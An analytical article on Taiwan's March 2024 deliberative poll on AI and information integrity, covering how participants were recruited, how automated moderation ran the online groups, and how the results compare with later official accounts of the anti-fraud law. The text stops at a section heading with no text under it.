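# Taiwan's 2024 deliberative poll on AI and information integrity, and the anti-fraud law that followed

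## What the poll was for and who ran it

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon in small online groups discussing how large internet platforms should use artificial intelligence against false and forged content. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) commissioned the exercise as a deliberative poll, in which researchers question a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing and time to talk, then question them again. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, still presents it in talks and interviews as a case of ordinary citizens setting rules for AI. In October 2026, Tang discussed the wider subject in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Frazier (2026) for the legal site Lawfare.

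### What a deliberative poll measures

James Fishkin, who teaches communication and political science at Stanford University, proposed deliberative polling in an *Atlantic Monthly* article in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. He started from the problem that ordinary polls mostly collect reactions to headlines. Few people have reason to study a policy when their one opinion will change nothing, which social scientists call rational ignorance.

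A deliberative poll begins with a random sample and a questionnaire. According to *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, organisers then send participants briefing materials with the case for and against each option. Participants discuss these in small groups with a trained moderator, and each group prepares questions for a panel of competing experts. At the end, everyone answers the original questionnaire again. The main result is the change in answers between the first round (the pre-test) and the second (the post-test).

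That change can be large. In a London poll in January 2010, the share of participants who wanted full disclosure of politicians' and officials' dealings with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. In South Korea in 2011, the share who thought the country should have nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. The lab chose these examples to promote the method, so they don't indicate the size of a typical shift, but they show that a proposal that appeals to people in a one-line survey question can lose support once they hear the arguments against it.

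In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin says the second set of answers is meant to show what the public would want done if it could consider the issue under good conditions. By good conditions he means accurate arguments on both sides, enough time to discuss them and a real chance to get questions answered. The answers are therefore meant to represent people who did not take part, most of whom will never read a briefing booklet on the subject. They concern what should be done, given people's values, and Fishkin does not expect an afternoon or a weekend of discussion to turn anybody into an expert.

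Whether the claim holds depends on how well the organisers meet several requirements. The sample has to resemble the population in attitudes as well as demographics, and be big enough for analysts to check both. An advisory board with differing views should vet the briefing, and moderators should stop anyone from dominating the discussion. Fishkin also wants a control group that answers the questionnaires without deliberating, because otherwise nobody can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news. If an exercise misses one of these requirements, its percentages still describe the people who took part, but generalising from them to the whole population is less reliable.

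Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both bring together a mini-public, a small group that organisers choose to resemble the whole population, to discuss a public question. In many citizens' assemblies, the members then draft proposals, vote on them and publish the result. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, one of the cases in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, recommended a digital services regulator and a digital ombudsperson's office. In a deliberative poll, each participant privately rates proposals that the organisers wrote beforehand, so the result is a set of individual ratings rather than a package the group has agreed on.

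Fishkin prefers a confidential questionnaire to a group verdict because small groups that must reach a verdict put pressure on dissenters, while the questionnaire works like a secret ballot. He also thinks a jury-style group of 25 or so is too small to test statistically whether it resembles the public or whether its changes of mind are more than noise. The drawback is that participants cannot add to the questionnaire. They can argue for an idea the organisers left off in their group or raise it with the experts, but the results will not show how many of the others agreed.

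The event has several names, which can be confusing, but its design was Fishkin's. The Ministry of Digital Affairs called it a "citizens' deliberative assembly", and Tang usually calls it an alignment assembly or a citizens' assembly. In its published report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the ministry wrote that it had adopted the deliberative polling model. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, a case entry on Participedia, gives the decision method as an opinion survey.

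### The problem in early 2024

At the time, scammers were buying ads on Facebook and YouTube in which a well-known person appeared to recommend an investment. Between January 2023 and July 2024, the Criminal Investigation Bureau ordered platforms to take down 140,000 fake ads, more than 90% of them videos on those two sites, according to the Taipei Times (2024). One syndicate had spent NT$250 million on fraudulent ads in a year and a half, while the government's total 2023 budget for fraud-awareness campaigns was NT$42.53 million.

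The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry counted more than 30,000 fake celebrity ads a week in May 2024, two months after the poll. The ads used the faces of mayors, legislators, internet celebrities and business leaders, and most of the celebrities worked in finance. The count doesn't show how many ads used deepfakes (video, images or sound that AI has generated or altered to imitate a real person), because a stolen photograph with an invented quotation also counts as a fake ad.

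Fraud was one of several concerns. When the ministry explained the poll, it listed forged videos of celebrity press conferences, indecent photographs with someone else's face added, and fake government press releases and documents. Taiwan had also just held a presidential election, in January 2024. Before the election, in an interview that the Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang had warned that persuasion campaigns once needed the resources of a state, but generative AI now let anyone run one at almost no cost. In April, Tang told technology companies that there had been manipulation attempts around the election and that Taiwan had countered them "pretty well".

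The government did not want an official to decide what is false and have it removed. Lin (2026) points out in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that Taiwan has protected free speech since it democratised in the 1990s, under doctrines borrowed largely from US constitutional law. Legislators therefore added safeguards when they wrote a rule on election deepfakes in May 2023. A candidate has to ask the police for a forensic examination, and can demand that a platform remove the deepfake within two days only if the police confirm the forgery. Lin concludes that these safeguards made the law largely useless, because nobody reported an election deepfake through it in three years.

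Tang has said that Taiwan "simply cannot do top-down censorship". In one retelling, Tang said the question for the public was how to uphold information integrity without harming freedom of expression. Officials who write rules about truth online look less like censors if they can point to what a representative sample of the public wanted. The ministry came close to saying this when it wrote that citizen participation gave "a representative basis for the legitimacy of national governance".

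### Who did what

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' press release *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* lists four hosts. One was the Administration for Digital Industries, the ministry's agency for the digital sector, which conducted the event on the ministry's behalf. Researchers at the Institute of Science, Technology and Society at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (the NYCU team) ran the poll and analysed the answers. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, contributed the method and the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, software that automatically moderates small-group video discussions.

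The NYCU team and the Stanford lab had previously worked together on national online deliberations about net-zero emissions and responsible AI innovation. The ministry dates these to 2021 and 2022, while Liu dates them to 2022 and 2023.

The fourth host, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, is a public applied-research body, and its role is the least clear of the four. The ministry counts it among the organisers, while Liu lists it with the ministry and the Administration for Digital Industries as one of the bodies that commissioned the poll. Neither describes what its staff did on the day. The institute was connected to the poll's subject through its work helping the ministry test AI systems.

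The ministry commissioned the poll, published the results, and had a stake in some of the answers, since the participants were to consider how far the government should supervise platforms and what the ministry's own testing centre should test. This is not unusual for a government consultation, but it is a reason to look closely at the wording of the questions and summaries.

### Alignment assemblies and the AI evaluation centre

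The poll was one of a series of alignment assemblies. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to act as people want it to, and an alignment assembly asks the public how they want AI to act. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Alignment Assemblies project in May 2023 as a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-governmental organisation. Other partners included Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*, the aim was to reach a public consensus in Taiwan about what people need from AI and what risks they see in it.

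The ministry's first large effort was a pair of workshops called "Democratizing AI Futures", held in Taipei and Tainan in August and September 2023. They combined in-person discussion with an online stage on Polis, software that lets people post short statements and vote on one another's. Tang later said the workshops had produced a "constitutional" document, a set of written principles, for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists three main concerns about AI's effects on society, one of which is how to identify information correctly while generative AI changes.

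The ministry made that concern the topic of its 2024 public consultation and called it "information integrity". Tang explained where the term came from at a meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April 2024, according to the ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. It came from the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online, which a group of governments had signed. Tang said the declaration defined it as "an information ecosystem that produces accurate, trustworthy and reliable information", where people can rely on what they find and still encounter a range of ideas.

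The poll's answers were meant for the AI Product and System Evaluation Center, which the ministry had opened on 6 December 2023. The centre was to write tests for AI products, beginning with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Private laboratories would later apply the tests. *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023), from Taipei Tech, where the launch took place, lists the draft test items as safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security.

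At the April meeting, Tang explained why a testing centre would need a public assembly. Software can check some of the criteria by itself, such as whether a model translating into Taiwanese Mandarin uses 馬鈴薯, the usual word for potato in Taiwan, rather than 土豆, the usual word in mainland China. Other criteria need expert review or input from society, because someone has to decide what they mean before anyone can write a test. Tang said the assemblies were for these criteria. Information integrity was not among the ten items, and one of the proposals that participants rated on 23 March was to add it.

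The poll's stated purpose in spring 2024 was mainly to help set a technical standard. The ministry wrote that the opinions would help to establish "more comprehensive and balanced AI evaluation standards", and added in its press release that they would be a reference for AI policy more broadly.

The ministry reported on fraud separately from the alignment assemblies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2024), a status report to the legislature from that March, opens with a list of anti-fraud measures: a text-message number, 111, that only government bodies can use; a scheme that had blocked 41,315 scam domains by the end of January; checks on payment companies; and restrictions on the game credits that fraudsters like to collect. The list does not include platform advertising. The assemblies appear much later, in a chapter on ties with other democracies and digital resilience.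 The ministry was also not yet in charge of online advertising. On 17 April, Tang told the companies that it had become the competent authority for large advertising platforms that week.

### The four topics

The organisers split the afternoon into two sessions and four topics. The Stanford lab's own page, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, has the same four as the ministry's report:

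1. whether it is better for large platforms to regulate themselves more strictly or for the government to supervise them more closely;
2. how large platforms should use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity;
3. how they should use AI to help users maintain information integrity;
4. how they should use AI to enhance the standards of information integrity.

All four topics concern platforms and information integrity in general, and none mentions fraud or advertising. The wording of the last three differs by little more than a verb, so the proposals under each are what distinguish them. The supervision topic covered heavy fines and the suspension of AI systems that break the standards. "Analyse" covered the detection and labelling of AI-generated material. "Maintain" covered the sources that a platform's chatbot should draw on and the suspension of users who seriously violate the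 standards. "Enhance" covered the disclosure of algorithms and civic oversight of fact-checkers. A participant angry about scam ads could have raised them under almost any topic, since a forged endorsement is a kind of forged content.

The ministry's published account described a general poll on platforms and information integrity, with results that would inform AI testing and that also fitted an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently drafted. Tang has since said that the government convened an assembly in response to fraudulent deepfake ads, and that more than 85% of its members were happy with a bundle of policies that then became law.

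## Recruiting the participants and running the discussion

According to Liu, the organisers invited people by sending 200,000 texts to randomly generated mobile numbers, using the government's 111 number so that recipients could tell the survey link was not a scam. Tang said on a call with British officials and consultants in May 2024 that about 170,000 of the texts got through, according to the transcript, archive.tw's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024).

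The NYCU team received 1,760 valid replies, which is 0.88% of the texts sent, or just over 1% of those that arrived. It selected participants from these to match Taiwan's population by sex, age and region. On 23 March, 447 people attended both sessions, about one for every 450 texts sent. The analysis covers the 436 who stayed throughout and completed both questionnaires.

Statisticians call this stratified random sampling. The team divides the people who replied into strata, such as women aged 40 to 59 in the south, and draws at random from each stratum until that stratum's share of places is filled. If young men in Taipei reply twice as often as everybody else, they still don't get twice as many places. But the method doesn't correct for differences within a stratum. A southern woman of 50 who answers a government survey about AI and then gives up a Saturday afternoon may be more interested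 in technology, or more trusting of the government, than one who deleted the text.

Some imbalance remains when people drop out, so the team also weighted the answers by iterative proportional fitting. For example, if women make up 45% of a sample but 50% of the population, the analyst multiplies the weight of each woman's answers by 50/45, or 1.11, and of each man's by 50/55, or 0.91. Adjusting for age group in the same way slightly upsets the balance between the sexes, and adjusting for region disturbs both. The analyst therefore repeats the three adjustments, with smaller corrections each time, until sex, age and region all match the population figures.

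Afterwards the team ran chi-square tests, which check whether the gap between two sets of proportions is larger than chance would produce. A sample weighted to match the population on sex, age and region should pass a test on those traits, so the result is little evidence of whether the participants were typical in other ways.

### How closely the participants resembled Taiwan

Tang's description of the group as "statistically the same as the wider polity" is reasonable for sex, age and most regions, because the team selected and weighted people to match the population on these, but it is wrong for education. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that 53.6% of participants had a college degree and another 34.7% a graduate degree, so about 88% had been through higher education, compared with roughly half of Taiwanese adults. About 51 of the 436 participants had left education after high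 school or earlier, whereas a group that matched the country would have had around 200.

The reported weighting does not include education. Adding it would not have solved the problem, because each of those 51 people would have had to count as more than four people, and the estimate for half the population would have depended on a few dozen answers.

The organisers also missed a sampling target. They planned for 53.6% of participants to need a computer or the internet at work, the share of Taiwan's employees given in a National Development Council report, but 404 of the 436 participants (92.7%) did. The ministry published both figures without comment, along with a statement that the team had selected a sample to match the lower one. The skew could affect answers on the subject of the poll, because office workers with degrees may well find labels, reporting tools and published algorithms more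 useful than a retired farmer who sees scam ads on a phone would.

The NYCU team recruited some participants outside the random texts, by sending the same survey link to registered digital and news media companies and sharing it on online social networks. It aimed to find about 50 digital practitioners this way and put them in five separate groups. One argument for this is that people who produce media for a living know what a labelling rule would involve, and in separate groups they can't dominate the other participants.

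The final numbers are unclear, though. The ministry counted 12 practitioner groups, and 104 practitioners among the 436 people in the analysis, while Tang told technology companies in April that there had been 120. Part of the ministry's description of its methods is still written as a plan, noting that the organisers will adjust the proportions later, and in one passage the ministry seems to count the 50 hand-recruited practitioners in addition to the 436. It is therefore impossible to tell how many practitioners were recruited through the texts and how many through the companies. Practitioners also sent 573 of the 1,760 valid replies. If any of these replies came through the companies, the true response rate to the texts was below 0.88%.

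Nobody from Kinmen or Matsu, two groups of islands close to the Chinese coast, took part. A perfectly proportional sample of this size would include only about three people from there, so their absence hardly changes the percentages. But it fits poorly with what Tang said in an August 2025 interview on archive.tw. A political scientist asked whether any populations had been hard to bring in, and Tang answered "Not at all", citing cheap broadband in rural communities and on outlying islands.

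Tang gave a better defence in the call with the British officials. Tang said that the people with a stake in information integrity are those who are online, which is nearly everyone in the relevant age groups. Some elderly participants were glad not to have to travel to Taipei or Tainan. These are good reasons to hold the event online, but they don't address the low response rate, since more than 99% of the texts brought no valid reply.

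Fishkin asks for a sample that resembles the population in its attitudes too. The ministry did not publish a comparison between the participants' opinions and those of the roughly 1,300 people who answered the survey but did not take part, which would have been a useful check. The team selected people by age, so the share of participants over 60 (29.4%) mostly reflects its quotas, although the ministry took it as a sign that this age group was less interested.

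The ministry's count by sex also contains an error. It lists 233 men and 213 women, which adds up to 446, but the stated total is 436. The percentages beside them, 51.2% and 48.8%, suggest that there were 223 men.

The figures show that the participants were well-educated computer users with a good spread of ages and regions. They were more varied than the people who usually attend government consultations, who tend to be those who care most about the issue, but they still did not closely represent Taiwan's population.

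### The briefing and the afternoon

The NYCU team drafted a booklet that introduced generative AI and information integrity and gave arguments for and against each proposal. On 6 February, about six weeks before the event, an advisory committee of seven scholars and experts met to comment on the booklet and suggest people for the expert panel. The ministry did not name the seven in its report, so outsiders cannot check whether their views differed.

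The team also made two videos of about four and a half minutes each to play before the group discussions. They explained that ChatGPT, deepfakes and AI drawing software produce false information and very realistic forged images, and that people can also use AI to trace information to its source and check its authenticity. The videos summarize the problem fairly, but they also present AI as part of the remedy just before participants discuss how platforms should use it. The ministry's description of the videos does not mention any doubts about whether detection works.

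Participants then joined groups of about ten to discuss the four topics, two in each session. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed the Stanford platform that hosted the discussions, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that the two sessions had a total of two hours scheduled in the discussion rooms. In a typical session, a room spends 15 minutes choosing questions for the experts and about five on recorded instructions. If the Taiwanese rooms followed that pattern, they had around 80 minutes for discussion. The questionnaire covered 17 proposals, so a group that tried to discuss them all would have had less than five minutes for each, shared among about ten people.

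Four days after the event, Tang gave a more generous description in archive.tw's *Conversation with Stanford graduate students* (2024), speaking of people "talking very deeply for an entire day".

The Stanford and ministry records differ on the number of groups. The ministry counted 44, of which 32 were for general citizens, while Stanford's table lists 60 rooms. Counting each session's rooms separately would not by itself explain the difference, because 44 groups meeting twice would make 88. The table also lists 468 participants, while the ministry counted 447. Gelauff and colleagues say they count everyone the software assigned to at least one room, which generally gives a higher number than a published analysis. They give no similar explanation for the number of rooms.

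Each group sent two questions to a panel of experts in fields such as computer science, AI law, communication technology and computational linguistics. The ministry's report lists eight panelists, but its staff told the British officials there were ten. The 44 groups could have sent up to 88 questions, too many to answer in one session, and the ministry does not explain who chose among them. It sorted the questions into ten areas of concern. Participants asked how Taiwan would collect fines from foreign companies, and whether the fines would be larger than the profit from breaking the rules. They also asked how officials could judge whether AI-generated content was true without suppressing free speech.

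The ministry listed the panelists' academic fields but not their positions on the proposals. A lawyer and a linguist could both believe that platforms need more supervision, so it is unclear whether the panelists were the competing experts that Fishkin's model calls for.

### How the platform moderates a discussion

Software runs the rooms without a human or simulated chairperson. It displays the current topic with the arguments for and against, and controls who can speak. Participants click a button to speak. If no one else is speaking, the microphone opens for 45 seconds while a timer counts down. Otherwise they join a queue that the whole room can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask for a clarification, and the software pauses the speaker's timer. The developers also considered a weighted queue, which was slightly fairer, but early tests favoured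 a queue whose order people could follow.

If a room stays silent for 20 seconds, everyone in it gets a prompt to speak. A participant who has said nothing for a while, typically three minutes, gets a private prompt, whereas a human moderator would have to call on them in front of the group. Some prompts mention whichever of the listed arguments the group has discussed least.

The participants decide when they have finished with a topic. Any of them can start a private vote to move to the next one, and it passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. The software reminds the group of this option when it has used 90% of its time and again at 100%. At 120% it moves the group on regardless, except on the last topic, which has to end on time.

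In the final part of a session, each participant can propose a question for the experts. The others rank the proposals, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. The group then edits the questions, starting with the most popular, and ranks them twice more to pick the two it will send.

The software sends a question forward if enough people rank it highly, and its developers deliberately avoided pushing groups towards agreement. The groups sent out questions for experts rather than policy ideas. Tang has described the process differently, saying that participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further.

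Almost all of these features existed by March 2024. According to their list of changes, the developers added the 120% rule in 2020, random assignment of arriving participants to rooms in 2021, and prompts about neglected arguments in May 2022. Organisers can switch several features off, but the ministry's description of the event mentions time limits, a speaking order, encouragement for quieter members and live transcripts, so the main ones were running.

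### What the AI did

Most of the platform consists of timers, queues and vote counting, which would work without AI. Gelauff and colleagues list a few uses of AI: speech recognition produces the live transcripts, and other models estimate whether a contribution is abusive or off-topic and track which arguments the group has covered. When the software flags a remark as abusive, a human supervisor decides what to do. A ministry official told the British visitors that an "AI robot" would lead each group, which greatly overstates the software's abilities. Tang's description of it as "a glorified chess clock" is closer to the truth.

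In later accounts, Tang described a far larger role for AI. In the August 2025 interview, Tang said that language models processed the transcripts of 45 rooms in the background. While people were still talking, the organisers used the results to prepare a package of proposals that most participants could accept, and read it back to the participants and experts. Tang's examples included digital signatures on political ads, liability for platforms that carry unsigned ads, and slower connections to ByteDance's servers if the company refused to accept liability. In another interview, Tang said that participants voted on the final package by the end of the day.

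The ministry's report describes none of these steps. According to the report, the groups talked, put questions to the experts and filled in the post-test. The post-test repeated the pre-test's questions, so it could not have included a package written during the afternoon.

Tang's remarks in spring 2024 also fit poorly with the later account. On the May call, one of the British visitors asked about scepticism towards AI analysis. Tang replied that the ministry had not used Talk to the City, a tool that uses a language model to group transcripts by opinion, when it drafted the Anti-Fraud Act. Staff had relied on "old-fashioned reading" of the material from the Stanford platform. In another conversation on archive.tw, apparently from the same weeks, Tang said that the raw data "may also be AI analyzed, actually, now that I think of it". That would be an odd remark if language models had already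 analysed the data during the event.

Other records also suggest this. For the 2023 workshops, the Ministry of Digital Affairs credited the AI Objectives Institute, which works on Talk to the City, with an interactive report on the results. The 2024 report has no such credit. Stanford's platform has an AI feature that condenses the groups' submissions into a short list for the panel, but its developers didn't add it until April 2025, and it usually produces questions for experts.

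The only evidence that AI helped to write a policy package during the event is Tang's later recollection. The documents from 2024 describe people reading transcripts. Somebody at the ministry may still have run the transcripts through a language model that afternoon, since the organisers had the text and the tools existed. Until a copy of the package or the analysis turns up, though, it is safer to conclude only that AI transcribed the discussion and helped to keep it orderly.

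### Automated and human moderation compared

Cost was one reason for choosing the software. Tang said the Administration for Digital Industries had found that it could spend a couple of thousand US dollars instead of paying for a venue and high-speed rail tickets. The saving is worthwhile only if people discuss things about as well without a human moderator.

Two randomised trials, both summarised by Gelauff and colleagues, have compared the Stanford platform with in-person discussion. In Finland in 2023, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three formats: an in-person meeting with a human moderator, an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Participants discussed drug policy and taxes on fuel and motoring, and their opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. Mirko Reul and colleagues ran the second trial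 in Nepal in 2025, on agricultural policy. They used only audio, because the technical conditions were harder, and their results mostly matched the Finnish findings.

This is good evidence that the software does not spoil a deliberative poll, but it has limits as a guide to Taiwan. The Finnish participants had nearly six scheduled hours in their rooms, about three times as long as the Taiwanese. The Nepalese had an hour and a half, which is closer, but during their trial a fault stopped the platform from showing its prompts to quiet participants. The trial therefore tested the queue and the timers without one of the platform's main tools for drawing people in. The developers list the fault as running from February 2025 to February 2026, so it did not affect the Taiwanese poll. Also, two formats can shift opinions equally far even if the arguments in one are worse.

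The Taiwanese participants liked the platform. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave it 8.47 for offering everyone a chance to take part and 8.12 for how equally people did so. They gave it lower scores for ensuring that the groups considered opposing views (7.56) and for whether the discussion covered the important aspects of the topics (7.04). They rated the group discussions at 7.01 overall, a point below the booklet and the expert session. The ministry had no human-moderated groups to compare them with, so the lower score could be due to the software, the short time or the large number of proposals.

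## What participants thought before and after

The 436 participants in the analysis answered most questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was the most supportive answer. The NYCU team compared the average scores before and after the event, using a paired t-test to check whether the average change in each person's answer was larger than chance would produce. The team also grouped the scores, counting 0 to 4 as disagreement, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as agreement. Most of the percentages that the Ministry of Digital Affairs published are the share of participants who scored 6 to 10.

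The percentages count any score of 6 or higher as agreement, so a drop from 10 to 6 doesn't change them but a drop from 6 to 5 does. A lower percentage therefore doesn't show that people turned against a proposal, since some may only have moved to neutral. The ministry did not publish the neutral and opposed shares, and it gave average scores for only one of the 17 proposals.

### Support for the proposals

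The ministry reported agreement in the post-test and the change since the pre-test. The "before" column below comes from subtracting one from the other.

| Proposal | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
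| The government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should make users label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
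| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Platforms should put lessons on spotting AI content in users' feeds | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| Platforms should disclose the AI algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Participants' support was very high before they discussed the proposals. The ministry reported a change in agreement for 15 of the 17 proposals, and all 15 started between 83% and 93%. This is unsurprising because most of the proposals, such as fining companies that abuse AI, name a harm and offer a remedy without mentioning a drawback.

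Agreement then fell on 14 of the 15 proposals. Apart from algorithm disclosure, the falls ranged from 1.0 to 9.3 percentage points and averaged 4.7, or about 20 people out of 436. Large majorities still supported these proposals at the end of the afternoon.

The algorithm disclosure proposal had a net loss of about 120 supporters, and the ministry did not explain why. Perhaps participants heard that scammers could study a published algorithm to get around it, or that companies would have to reveal trade secrets. Both are guesses, but support for the other three proposals under the same topic fell by only 4.3 to 9.3 points, so something specific to this one must have put people off.

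This was by far the largest change in the poll, but the ministry left it out of its short summary of the results. The summary gives figures for the proposals on platform responsibility, AI detection, and adding information integrity to the evaluation centre's criteria. It mentions that support for the last two rose, but not that support for platform responsibility fell.

One of those two rises is also tiny, from an average score of 8.14 to 8.19 for the new evaluation criterion. With 436 people, a rise of 0.05 would be statistically significant in a t-test only if individual changes had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, and people's answers on a scale this long usually vary by more than that. It is safer to say that support stayed at about the same high level, with 87.9% in agreement afterwards.

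### Platforms or the government?

The poll did not settle its first topic, the choice between self-regulation and government supervision. Participants rated platform responsibility and government responsibility separately, so they could agree with both. Since 85.3% agreed with one and 86.2% with the other, at least 71.5% agreed with both (85.3 + 86.2 − 100).

Two parties can't both have primary responsibility for the same thing. Participants may have read "primary" as "a lot of", or just wanted somebody to deal with the problem. A question that made them choose between the two, or divide 100 points of responsibility between them, would have revealed more.

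Even so, the ministry's summary gives the first figure as support for more self-regulation, without the second. Liu likewise reports that about 85% of participants supported stronger self-regulation by platforms. Slightly more people wanted the government to take the lead, and nearly as many wanted large fines, so a reader who saw only the 85% figure might wrongly conclude that the public preferred self-regulation.

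### Whether the discussion made people more cautious

In the ministry's reading, attitudes became "cautious rather than extreme" and participants found the topics more complex than they had expected. In a short Japanese note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* ("Calls for platforms to take responsibility are declining in Taiwan's March 2024 deliberation"), Nishio observed that demands on platforms became milder but kept majority support, except for the detection of AI-generated content.

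Nishio's description fits the published figures, though "milder" understates the change in participants' views on algorithm disclosure. The ministry's claim that people moved away from extreme answers is harder to check, because the ministry did not publish the distribution of scores, which would show whether there were fewer 0s and 10s in the post-test.

The Taiwan poll also reported no control group, although Fishkin's method calls for one. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of a change in opinion came from the deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two larger deliberative polls that did have control groups, run with Meta on the Stanford platform in 2022 and 2023. Opinions in the control groups moved closer together without any briefing or discussion, apparently because answering a questionnaire leads people to think again.

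Goyal and colleagues also measured softening, the tendency of high scores to fall and low scores to rise. Participants who deliberated softened only marginally more than the controls. But discussion changed how participants ranked from least to most supportive more than re-asking alone did, on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. If the Taiwanese participants did give fewer extreme answers the second time, much of that softening might have happened without the discussion.

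Convergence alone wouldn't explain why agreement fell on so many proposals. Participants may have found the counterarguments persuasive, read something in the news, or been tired after a long afternoon and clicked closer to the middle. Any of these could have produced small falls in agreement on almost every question.

The two results that differ from the overall pattern are better evidence that the arguments influenced participants. Tiredness would not explain why people stopped supporting algorithm disclosure but still supported watermarks, or why support for AI detection rose. However, that increase was small, and the introductory videos had presented AI as part of the remedy.

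### How precise the percentages are

If the 436 participants were a simple random sample of Taiwan's adults, the standard error of the 85.5% who supported large fines would be √(0.855 × 0.145 / 436), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or 3.3 points, so the true figure would probably be between 82.2% and 88.8%.

The real uncertainty is larger. Weighting the answers usually widens the margin, and so does discussion, because group members who have heard the same arguments in the same room no longer answer independently. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05 between members' answers, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, and the margin would grow to about 4 points. The formula also doesn't account for bias, and this sample had far too many graduates and relied on the roughly one person in a hundred who replied to the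 text.

The changes are even harder to judge, because their margins of error depend on how many people changed their answers. Support for platform responsibility fell by 3.2 points, a net loss of 14 people. If 30 people stopped agreeing and 16 started, the margin of error on the change would be about 3.0 points, and the fall would just count as statistically significant. If 50 stopped and 36 started, the margin would be about 4.2 points, and the fall could easily be chance.

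The NYCU team had each participant's answers and ran statistical tests, but the ministry did not publish the test results for each question. A fall of 27.5 points is too large to be chance, but a fall of 1.0 point might well be. Readers would need the test results to judge the changes in between.

### Knowledge, trust and views of AI

Participants also took a short quiz before and after the event. The average number of correct answers rose from 3.48 to 3.97. The ministry did not say how many questions there were, so it is unclear whether 3.97 is a good score. Some of the gain may have come from taking the same quiz twice.

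After the event, participants were more likely to see benefits in AI and also more likely to see harms. The share who thought it had a positive effect on their daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, while the share who saw a negative effect more than doubled, rising by 18.8 points to 34.9%. Both shares also rose for their work and personal lives. The same person can find a chatbot useful and worry about forged videos, so both shares could rise together. The results suggest that the event gave people new reasons for concern as well as enthusiasm.

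The share of participants who considered their opinion important in their community rose from 43.5% before the event to 60.8% afterwards. When asked how far their attitudes and positions on AI had changed, participants gave an average of 6.22 out of 10, one of the lowest scores in the evaluation.

Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%. According to archive.tw, Tang told British officials on a call in May 2024 that the ministry had asked about this because legislators were questioning whether people trusted it to hold companies such as Facebook and TikTok to account. The ministry could then show the legislators the results.

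That gave the ministry an interest in a good result. It had also commissioned the poll, and participants may have felt friendlier towards an organisation that had just spent an afternoon asking for their opinions. Trust in scholars and experts rose by 9.8 points to 71.2%, and trust in people in their community rose by 8.2 points to 48.4%. Because the three increases were similar, the event probably made participants more trusting in general. The ministry reported no follow-up survey to check whether this lasted.

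### The written recommendations

The ministry's report also contains written recommendations, grouped under three headings. The first is standards and penalties. Some participants wanted platforms to set themselves stricter rules based on industry norms and international standards. Others wanted the government to set strict standards, impose heavy fines, and suspend AI systems that damage information integrity until they are reviewed and improved. This is a fairer account of the first topic than the 85% figure in the ministry's summary.

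Under the second heading, participants wanted platforms to get better at detecting false content and the public to get better at recognising it. They wanted generative AI to draw on varied sources, mainly peer-reviewed science and mainstream news. They also leaned towards giving every user a unique but anonymous digital ID.

Under the third heading, evaluation, participants wanted the authorities to publish the criteria for judging AI systems, certify platforms and rate how trustworthy they are, and involve citizens as well as experts.

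Some of these ideas, including the digital IDs and the trust ratings, were not among the 17 proposals. Participants raised these themselves, and a questionnaire could not have recorded them. The ministry did not say how many groups raised each idea or how many people agreed with it.

Some recommendations may also have started out as questions. One concern that the ministry drew from the groups' questions to the experts was whether citizens should take part in making policy, rather than leaving it to experts and scholars. This appears in the recommendations as something participants wanted, although the groups may only have been asking whether it was a good idea. The same happened with publishing the evaluation criteria.

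The poll results also don't fully support the ministry's statement that participants strongly recommended education and prevention. Support for lessons in users' feeds fell by 9.3 points, the second-largest drop in the poll. Only 75.0% wanted platforms to offer training to people who often see misinformation, the lowest figure apart from algorithm disclosure. Participants may have wanted schools or the government to do the teaching, but the questionnaire had no question about that.

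### The claim that 85% backed a bundle

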